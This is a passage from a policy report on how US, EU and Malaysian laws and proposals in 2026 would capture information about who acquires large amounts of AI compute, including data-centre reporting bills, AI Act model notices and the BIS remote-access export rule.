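Dividing the job between recipients has already left a gap in the draft. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the draft doesn't specify which federal regulator would impose or collect penalties where no state has opted in. The penalties are up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for knowing violations. Where states do opt in, operators could face stricter enforcement in some than in others. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4213, uses the same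 25-megawatt threshold and also has operators report to the state.

Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183, and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version, S. 4727, a day later under the same title, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A 2024 predecessor would have made reporting voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The new bill would require annual reports and count adjacent or connected sites as one data centre, so an operator could not stay under 50 megawatts by splitting its servers between two neighbouring buildings.

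This environmental bill comes closest to covering computing power. The EPA's guidelines would have to include electricity capacity and "performance per watt", and multiplying those two gives a site's approximate total performance. The calculation would work only if the EPA chose to measure performance in operations per second and the operator separated its AI servers from everything else. An environmental regulator would have little reason to do it. Outsiders might be unable to, because the EPA would withhold confidential commercial information from its website.

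Power is a fair proxy for compute when a law is written. Counting only the servers' power, 25 megawatts can run about 19,600 H100s and 50 megawatts about 39,200. Both thresholds are therefore lower than the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take about 64 megawatts of H100s, and the reports would include any single-site H100 cluster large enough for the order to cover. But thresholds in megawatts become outdated as chips improve, for much the same reason as thresholds in FLOP. If a later chip did three times as much work per watt, a cluster that met the order's threshold would need only about 21 megawatts and could go unreported under both bills.

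Warner's other bill, S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines a frontier model by its capabilities, with no compute threshold. A new board in NIST would determine which capabilities count. The provider would have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. It would also have to enter the model in a NIST register. A provider that withheld access from the NSA would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Both duties apply when a company brings a model to market, long after it has obtained the chips. A developer that trained a model and kept it for internal use would apparently have neither duty.

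Suppose all three bills passed, and a developer rented an 80-megawatt AI data centre, trained a model there and released it. The site's operator would file with the Energy Department and EPA (or the state), and again with EPA. The developer would deal with the NSA and NIST. Four federal agencies would each have some of the information, but none would know how many chips the developer had rented, or from whom. Merging the files would be of limited help, because the hardware reports don't have to name the customer. Even if one office received all the reports, the bills would not replace a duty to report acquisitions.

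One 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would use a single federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would give CAISI a legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Developers would report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. Licensed private auditors would also send CAISI their findings on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

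The summary includes no duty to report chips, clusters or rentals, and it mentions data centres only as subjects for study. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a similar approach in Anthropic's draft bill, under which developers would report major incidents to Commerce and outside evaluators would report imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. Proposals since S. 5616 have therefore kept a single recipient in Commerce, but for information about models rather than computing resources.

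### A self-regulatory body like finance's

A rival plan would leave much of the work to an organisation outside the government, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The firms must join and fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) traces the idea of a FINRA-style body for AI from his own proposal that April to a Google white paper in June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls the body a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*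 by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan and that the SEC would oversee the new body.

Claims Journal (2026) reports that under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts would review models, and the body would design tests with government agencies and the national laboratories. The reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling in the US market. The plan is about testing models and contains little about who holds the hardware.

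Thomas's more detailed design comes closer to it through its funding. He would fund the body by charging compute providers a percentage of spending on compute. Collecting the charge would require reliable figures for each provider's total sales. Providers would not have to list their customers, but the figures would create a reporting channel from the companies that know those customers best. He would also make membership compulsory for any developer with a model trained on 10²⁶ operations or more.

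He considers many of the same options for a supervisor as the senators listed. He thinks the SEC understands self-regulation but lacks the technical staff and security clearances, so he chooses an enlarged CAISI inside Commerce, close to where S. 5616 had put its office.

Supporters argue that a private body could pay AI engineers' salaries, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year each, and could write rules faster than an agency. The main objection is that companies would be regulating themselves. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that private bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. To address the objection, Thomas proposes a board with two or three more independent members than industry members.

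That may be enough for writing test standards, but it's less reassuring for records of compute purchases, because the industry members would help govern an office that knew their rivals' expansion plans. Thomas also wants developers to lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. A self-regulatory body could safely receive acquisition reports only if it kept them from both groups, and in that case it might be simpler to send them straight to the supervising agency.

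AI companies disagree about who should oversee them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, while OpenAI's Sam Altman favours an international forum led by the United States. For domestic oversight, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stronger CAISI that would evaluate models but could not stop their release. The proposal also calls for tighter export controls on chips but does not propose that companies report their compute purchases.

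Since then, the administration has produced a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord relies mainly on internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### Where the bills stand

As of early December 2026, none of these bills is law. S. 5054 went to the Senate Finance Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5054 (119th) Congressional Activities*) and S. 5061 to the Senate Commerce Committee. H.R. 9183 went to the House committees on Science and on Energy and Commerce, and S. 4727 to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsor would have to introduce it again. King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's two bills were unlikely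 to pass in time.

The next Congress may be more receptive to these bills, since their sponsors are all Democrats and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects new bills on data centres and frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Trump, who would have to sign the bills or have his veto overridden, has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

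Data-centre reporting looks like the easier part, since members of both parties have taken up complaints about electricity bills. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for H.R. 9340, a bill about who pays for grid upgrades, but Senate Democrats then blocked it. That bill applies to data centres above 100 megawatts, and Broadband Breakfast suggests Congress might use the same threshold for environmental reports. The reports would then cover only data centres with at least about 78,000 H100s, and would no longer include a cluster that just met the 2023 order's threshold in 8-bit arithmetic.

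A bill for a single compute office would face a further obstacle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The 2026 bills already partly follow those boundaries. The Senate's environment committee has the bill that would send reports to the EPA, and its commerce committee has the one that would give NIST a register. An office that collected hardware reports for energy, trade and security officials would cut into the jurisdictions of several committees.

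## The European Union: model notices and a data-centre database

The European Union already requires two filings like those in the 2026 US bills. Under the AI Act, developers notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their largest general-purpose models. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data-centre operators report their sites' power and water use each year. The Commission can read both sets of filings. If together they showed who was acquiring large amounts of compute, the EU could do without a separate duty to report acquisitions.

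### Notices about models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, then has extra duties to assess and reduce the model's risks. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), such models each cost tens of millions of euros to train, and only a handful of companies were developing them. The Commission can update the threshold as the technology changes.

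The European Commission's *Article 52* reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger matters more for early warning. A cluster that only just met the US hardware threshold, running at 40 per cent of its peak, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. If the two weeks always ran from when the model met the threshold, the notice could arrive after training had finished.

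The law's drafters expected providers to know well before then. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces their explanation that training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". The Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2025. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that they extend the duty to the planning phase. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

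A developer can make the forecast by multiplying the number of chips it has reserved by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed it expects to achieve. For 5,000 H100s running for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak, the result is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer would have to notify. At 25 per cent of peak, it is about 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. A pessimistic assumption about efficiency could therefore delay the notice, although the developer would still have to file it if the run actually passed the threshold.

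This notice is the closest thing in EU law to a report of a compute acquisition. A company that decided on 16 April to start a training run above the EU threshold would have to notify the Commission by the end of the month. That deadline works better than the fixed quarterly dates that BIS proposed, under which a company could have waited three months to report a new cluster.

But the duty depends on there being a model, so a company has nothing to notify if it buys 50,000 chips to answer customers' queries, to rent out, or before deciding what to train. The model must also be general-purpose. PPC Land quotes the guidelines as excluding a model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, so a specialised biological model could fall outside the duty however much compute it used. The duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market, so they probably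 don't cover a model that its developer never offers there.

The notice only has to include the information that shows the model meets the threshold. A provider might include the number of chips in its calculation, but Article 52 does not require it to say who supplied them or where they are.

With its notice, a provider can submit an argument that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The list names the models but not the hardware used to train them.

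If a provider doesn't notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. But it first has to know that the model exists. Records of large chip purchases would be most useful for this, because they would show which companies could have trained such a model. The Commission has had little time to use these powers. The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, but EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

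### Reports about data centres

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the rules for the energy reports. They apply to any data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That would power about 390 H100s and their servers, which would take two years to perform 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak. Almost any European site that could train a notifiable model in a reasonable time is therefore above the threshold. The thresholds in the US bills are 50 or 100 times higher, at 25 or 50 megawatts.

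Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. The report covers:

- the site's name, owner, operator and municipality, and the month it opened;
- whether the operator runs it for its own company, offers colocation, or rents out the equipment too ("co-hosting");
- its installed power, floor area, backup arrangements, energy and water use, waste heat, refrigerants and renewable energy;
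- the performance of its servers, its storage capacity and its data traffic.

If a member state has its own reporting scheme, the operator files there and the report goes on to the European database. Otherwise the operator files directly with the database. Each member state can see the reports from its own territory, and the Commission can see them all. Both have to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The public gets national and EU-wide figures, such as the number of data centres, their total installed power and energy use, and their average efficiency. The top size class in these statistics starts at 10 megawatts, or about 7,800 H100s, so a site big enough to meet the US hardware threshold would be in the same class as one a sixth of its size.

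With yearly reporting, a large acquisition can go unreported for more than a year. An operator that opens a data centre in January 2027 first has to report it in May 2028. Expansions can also be hard to see, because operators report a weighted average when installed power changes during the year. Suppose a 10-megawatt site adds a 64-megawatt cluster on 1 December. If the operator weights by time, it will report about 15 megawatts the following May, when the site has 74.

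The figure for server performance looks more promising because it is meant to measure computing capacity. However, it comes from SERT, a standard test of server efficiency, and operators may calculate it by looking up each server's central processor in a table. That may work for ordinary servers, but most of an AI server's computing power is in its accelerator chips, and operators do not have to report the number or type of these chips. They need to report performance only for servers installed since the regulation took effect in 2024, though they may include older ones.

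The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. A month earlier, most member states had not yet written the directive into national law, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). The industry association EUDCA told operators that they had to report anyway, but authorities in states without a national law were poorly equipped to pursue operators that didn't.

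By March 2026 operators had completed two rounds of reporting, and the European Commission's staff had drafted changes in *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). The draft would add automatic checks for common errors and drop the data-traffic figures, which some operators had trouble producing. National authorities would confirm by 15 August each year that reporting on their territory was complete. The draft mentions auditing only as an option for a review in 2029, so for now the database depends on operators' own figures and whatever checks member states choose to make.

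The draft would also let operators report a data centre before it opened, giving the figures they expected after two years of operation. This would provide useful advance notice, but it is voluntary, and operators would do it mainly to get an energy label. The draft would exempt sites that exclusively support a member state's defence and civil protection from reporting, which would leave military compute out of the database.

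### What it would take to join them

| | AI Act notice | Data-centre report |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | the model's provider | the site's operator |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations in training | 500 kilowatts of installed equipment |
| Deadline | two weeks after the provider meets it, or knows that it will | 15 May, for the previous year |
| Who is named | the provider | the site's owner and operator |
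| Measure of compute | operations in the training run | power, server performance, storage |
| Does not have to include | chip supplier, site, date of acquisition | AI chips, tenants, cloud customers |
| What the public sees | a list of models | national and EU totals |

The developer in the earlier example rents 30,000 H100s from one provider while its subsidiary rents 30,000 from another. If both sites are in the EU and the developer plans a large training run, the Commission will learn the developer's name and how many operations the run will take. It will learn from the database, up to 16 months later, that two companies each operate a site with at least 38 megawatts of equipment, but nothing will connect either site to the developer. An official could estimate how much power the run needed and look for data centres of the right size, but many sites might fit, and a cloud provider's site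 can serve thousands of customers at once. The AI Act also covers models trained outside the EU, so the run may have taken place in the United States, at a site missing from the database because it covers only sites in the EU.

The energy regulation already defines two kinds of customer that an acquisition report would need to name: the "colocation customer" and the "co-hosting customer", who gets access to the operator's equipment. But operators don't have to identify either kind. A colocation operator that needs figures from its tenants may even collect them anonymously.

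To use the files together, the EU would have to add fields to both. Data-centre operators would report the type and number of AI chips, who owns them, when they arrived, and any customer controlling more than a set amount of compute. Model providers would report which sites and suppliers they planned to use, how many chips they had reserved and for how long. Both files would need the same identifiers for companies and sites. The Commission would also need a record of which companies belong to the same group, because otherwise the subsidiary's 30,000 chips would still look like a separate customer's.

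Operators would also have to report large changes within weeks, as model providers already do. If the Commission learns a customer's name 16 months after the contract, it can use the name to check an old model notice, but it gets no warning of a new one.

The Commission probably couldn't make all these changes alone. Under the AI Act it can revise the threshold and the criteria for designating models, but a list of chip suppliers goes well beyond the information needed to show that a model meets the threshold. So Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to amend Article 52 to require one. The Commission's power over data-centre reports comes from an energy efficiency directive, which lets it create a scheme for rating sustainability. A count of AI chips might fit within that scheme because it helps explain a site's energy use, but the names of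 cloud customers would be much harder to justify.

A new regulation would be cleaner than stretching either law. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the drafters would probably have to present the regulation as a single-market measure, for example one that spares companies 27 different national reporting duties.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The obvious place for such a duty is the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. The bill aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign cloud companies, three of which control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. Parliament and the Council have to agree on the text before it becomes law.

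Article 15 would have the Commission monitor the compute available in the EU, the demand for data-centre capacity, and the gap between the two, but would not require operators to supply any figures. The Commission's article-by-article summary of the proposal describes no register of chips and no duty to report purchases or new capacity. A central repository would record which cloud services meet the Act's standards for independence from foreign control, but would not list their customers.

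Under the proposal, member states would also set up one or more "single information points" to help data-centre developers in designated "acceleration zones" with building permits, environmental assessments and grid connections. Developers would have a right to this help but no obligation to use it. The EU's planned single entry point for cyber incidents would be closer to a reporting point, because companies would file their reports there. An information point could still receive details of a large site long before the energy database did, because developers have to apply for power and permits before they build. Those details would include the planned electricity demand but might not include who would rent the machines.

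Parliament or the Council could add a reporting duty to Article 15. Operators and cloud providers have the figures the Commission would need to measure capacity, and their reports would be more reliable than estimates from public sources. But the Commission can calculate a capacity gap from totals alone, so legislators who wanted the names of the companies acquiring the compute would have to give the article a second purpose.

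## Chips held abroad: the US rule of November 2026 and Malaysia's disclosure plan

The EU's data-centre database covers only sites in the EU, but a developer can rent compute in almost any country. For example, a customer in China may use an American company's chips in a Malaysian data centre. The US government can question whoever exports the chips, and the Malaysian government can question whoever imports them. In November 2026, the two governments announced within four days of each other that they would ask for more information.

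### How renting got around the chip controls

Since late 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of such chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article attributes this rise to Chinese companies, which couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them nearby. It adds that some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China.

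BIS had already dealt with parts of this trade. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that a company renting out compute to train models for Chinese firms was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed some chip sales to China if the buyer screened its own customers for unauthorised remote access. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the 2023 licence requirement still applied, as National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) reports. But BIS had set no limit in TPP on how much compute a data centre in a third country could rent to a Chinese company.

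The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. It also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

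### What triggers a licence

An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of compute to restricted companies. "Knows" includes being aware that this is highly probable. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, while National Law Review gives the number as 22.

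The threshold of about 758 H100s is equivalent to 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s, by National Law Review's estimates. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy more than twice that much computing power each year without a licence.

BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers", meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share work and operate as one. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the licence requirement applies. If the sites are not linked, each provides only 6.3 million TPP and the requirement does not apply.

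Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether to combine the chips when two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 at linked sites. Katten advises operators to keep a count for each customer group.

The rule may also fail to cover compute that one customer rents from several operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, for a total of 33 million TPP. If the operators had no other restricted customers, each would be providing about 11 million. On a literal reading, none of them would need a licence, and BIS would receive no notice of the contracts.

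The rule covers some customers that are not restricted themselves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's preamble extends the licence requirement to compute for a customer that trains or helps to train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. An Indian start-up that rented 1,000 H100s and supplied its model to a Chinese retailer could therefore put its cloud provider's next chip order at risk.

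The rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a US data centre because, as National Law Review points out, those chips have not been exported. Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to propose a separate duty for cloud providers with foreign customers, and that duty might have covered these rentals.

### When a data centre won't identify its customers

BIS expects exporters to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. The exporter must be able to give BIS this information. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, its failure "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a prohibited use, in wording quoted by National Law Review. The exporter must then either resolve the doubt before shipping or get a licence.

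The quoted text supports the presumption, but some summaries describe a milder rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) mention only a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve. The presumption would matter most in an enforcement case, because without it BIS would have to show what the exporter knew.

The presumption gives data centres a strong reason to provide information. A data centre that withholds it may not get its chips, whereas fines for failing to report work only if officials find the company that didn't report. The pressure is weaker on an operator that already has all the chips it needs. The presumption also treats an operator hiding a customer the same as one that doesn't know who the customer is.

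The obligations continue after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer that needs its authorisation. Whoever has the hardware at that point is responsible, even if they played no part in importing it. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centres run by US companies are not exempt.

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. BIS did not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it may be reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

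The one exception covers compute that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", such as tools that rank products in an online shop. The exporter must file a report to use the exception. Katten warns that the preamble conflicts with the rule's text on this point, because under the preamble operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

Although this is a licensing rule, it produces several kinds of record about who has compute:

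| Record | Who prepares it | Who holds it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-screening information | the foreign data centre | the exporter, which must be able to give it to BIS | how the data centre checks customers, and their links to restricted countries |
| Recommender-system report | the exporter | BIS | the customer, the TPP provided and the checks made |
| Licence application | the exporter or the data-centre operator | BIS | the proposed shipment or service |
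| Monthly report | the exporter | BIS | shipments to US-owned recipients in five countries |

Exporters therefore keep most of the information about customers, in separate files. BIS could ask for the files on all three operators in the 700-chip example and add up the contracts, but it would first need a reason to look. BIS would also learn little about a US or European developer that rented 30,000 chips abroad, because the screening is meant to find links to restricted countries.

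### Five countries and the UAE

The rule separately requires a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from most others. It will judge applications case by case, looking at US security, the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Commerce also says it may restrict imports or blacklist companies in response to countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA.

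Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need this licence, provided that the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Katten's opening summary says the recipients must report, but the body of its note gives the duty to the exporter, as do WilmerHale and A&O Shearman. The reports are due by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, each must state:

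- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock number, export-control class and TPP;
- the quantity and the date.

These monthly reports are the closest thing in current US law to a duty to report compute acquisitions. If an exporter sends 20,000 H100s to a US cloud company's site in Malaysia on 3 December 2026, BIS should have the details by 4 January. Its 2024 proposal for quarterly notices would have allowed a much longer delay. The reports also name the parent companies, so BIS can add a subsidiary's purchases to the rest of the group's.

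But the reports cover only five countries, and only recipients that BIS trusts enough to exempt from the licence. Other buyers in those countries have to go through licensing, so the reports and licence applications together should give BIS a fairly complete record of lawful shipments. Neither necessarily shows who will rent the chips. The 12 million TPP limit still applies under the exemption, so a US cloud company in Malaysia needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm.

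The United Arab Emirates gets separate treatment under a BIS rule of July 2026. That rule generally moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for recipients on an approved list. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the list includes:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
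- two UAE companies, G42 and Core42;
- eight US companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with their subsidiaries.

The two UAE companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. For anyone else, BIS presumes it will approve the licence. An approved list is simpler to administer than a headquarters test because officials can look up the name, but someone has to vet each company before adding it.

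### Whether renting out compute is an export

BIS used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations, as WilmerHale quotes it. BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any controlled goods, software or technology to the user.

The new rule works around this partly by regulating the sale of the chip. BIS makes the physical shipment of hardware abroad depend on what the data centre will do with it. This is the most secure part of the rule, because export controls have long taken account of a buyer's intended use.

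BIS's case is weaker when it treats a new customer as a new transfer. Suppose a Malaysian operator lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company in 2027. No hardware moves and the operator stays the same, yet BIS would require a licence. The operator could cite BIS's earlier advice to argue that it was only selling a service.

BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 control on exporting chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight, it now says the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" cases where that company receives the chips. BIS says the control also applies when the company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the total compute. It tells companies that broke the rule under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban,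 and companies that followed the earlier advice have clear grounds to complain.

The 50 per cent test may already have influenced the market. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business. Such a limit does little to satisfy the new threshold. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 49 per cent is about 78 million TPP, more than six times what the data centre may provide without a licence.

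The main evidence against BIS's claim of authority is its earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. An agency may want clearer authority without conceding that it has none, but a company suing BIS would cite that support. Congress had not passed the bill when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November, and like the other pending bills, it may lapse in January.

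Even if a court rejected BIS's authority over existing rentals, the operator would still need BIS's permission for many new chips. Under the rule, unlicensed data centres could face "future export restrictions", and that threat may be enough to make a growing company comply.

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with overwhelming support in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq (2026). Tracking could show whether chips sold to a site in Malaysia had moved to China, but not whether a Chinese company was renting them in Malaysia, so customer checks would still be needed.

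### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia already requires notice of US-origin AI chips moving out of or through the country, in addition to controls under its Strategic Trade Act 2010. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates the requirement to July 2026, while the Jakarta Post's version of the same story, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), dates it to July 2025. The earlier year is more likely, because a separate report, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), also dates the controls to 2025.

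On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a plan to cover imported chips that are intended to stay in the country. Data centres would be legally required to disclose how many graphics processing units (GPUs) they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know each site's location, its operator and the large cloud company involved. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating, and Johari wanted to keep monitoring projects after approval.

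Johari had in mind companies that had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then sent them abroad again. A government that recorded only the import would think the chips were still in the country. He also said that Malaysia could tell the US government, on request, which data centres were using particular chips, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026).

Electricity figures would help catch only crude cases. The servers for 5,000 H100s need about 6.4 megawatts at full load. If an operator declared 5,000 and the site drew half a megawatt, officials would have good reason to visit. But a reading of 5 megawatts could mean 5,000 chips that were sometimes idle, or about 3,900 running at full load with the rest missing.

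Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that chip models use different amounts of power, that cooling and other equipment make it harder to infer chip use from the total, and that chips may sit uninstalled for a long time. Reliable checks would require physical audits or a way to track individual chips. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give model and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites.

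By 24 November Johari had narrowed the plan to GPUs subject to US export controls. This reduces the paperwork and matches what the United States wants to know. But Malaysian officials will not learn the country's total AI compute, because a company could fill a data centre with chips outside US jurisdiction and declare none of them. If the United States changed its list of controlled chips, the chips that companies must declare in Malaysia would presumably change too.

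Two ministries share the work. Johari's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry tracks the approved projects and is gathering information about customers. The Digital Ministry, under Gobind Singh Deo, is drafting the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which it expects to introduce in Parliament in 2027 if the government approves. The ministry is also reviewing whether existing law can stop companies from re-exporting US-controlled chips. The two ministers jointly chair a task force on data centres.

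Gobind has announced a different aim for the bill from Johari's. He wants operators to notify the authorities when something goes wrong, such as a flood that damages a data centre, because no mechanism now requires them to. One office could receive both kinds of notice, but neither minister has said which ministry will hold the chip records.

### Operators who don't know the users

Johari's ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told reporters that this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. A law could override those agreements, but operators could still disclose only what they know, and Tan said that colocation operators in particular may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing capacity.

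The US rule creates the same problem for exporters. Suppose a tenant puts its own servers in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to customers over the internet. The tenant knows the customers, but the landlord may know only the tenant. If the exporter asks the landlord, an honest answer may not be enough to rebut the presumption of knowledge, so the exporter needs the information from the tenant.

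According to the note on Mondaq, even operators outside the United States may be liable if restricted chips are in their buildings through a tenant or subtenant. The civil penalty can reach about $370,000 for each violation or twice its value, whichever is greater. Operators therefore have good reason to write leases that require tenants to identify their customers, whatever Malaysia's law eventually says. Tan wanted the government to prioritize a secure and confidential way for companies to report, so that officials could find the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

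### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, has been the public test of these arrangements. It faces allegations that its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, may have been used to channel Nvidia chips to Chinese users. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of companies subject to special export restrictions.

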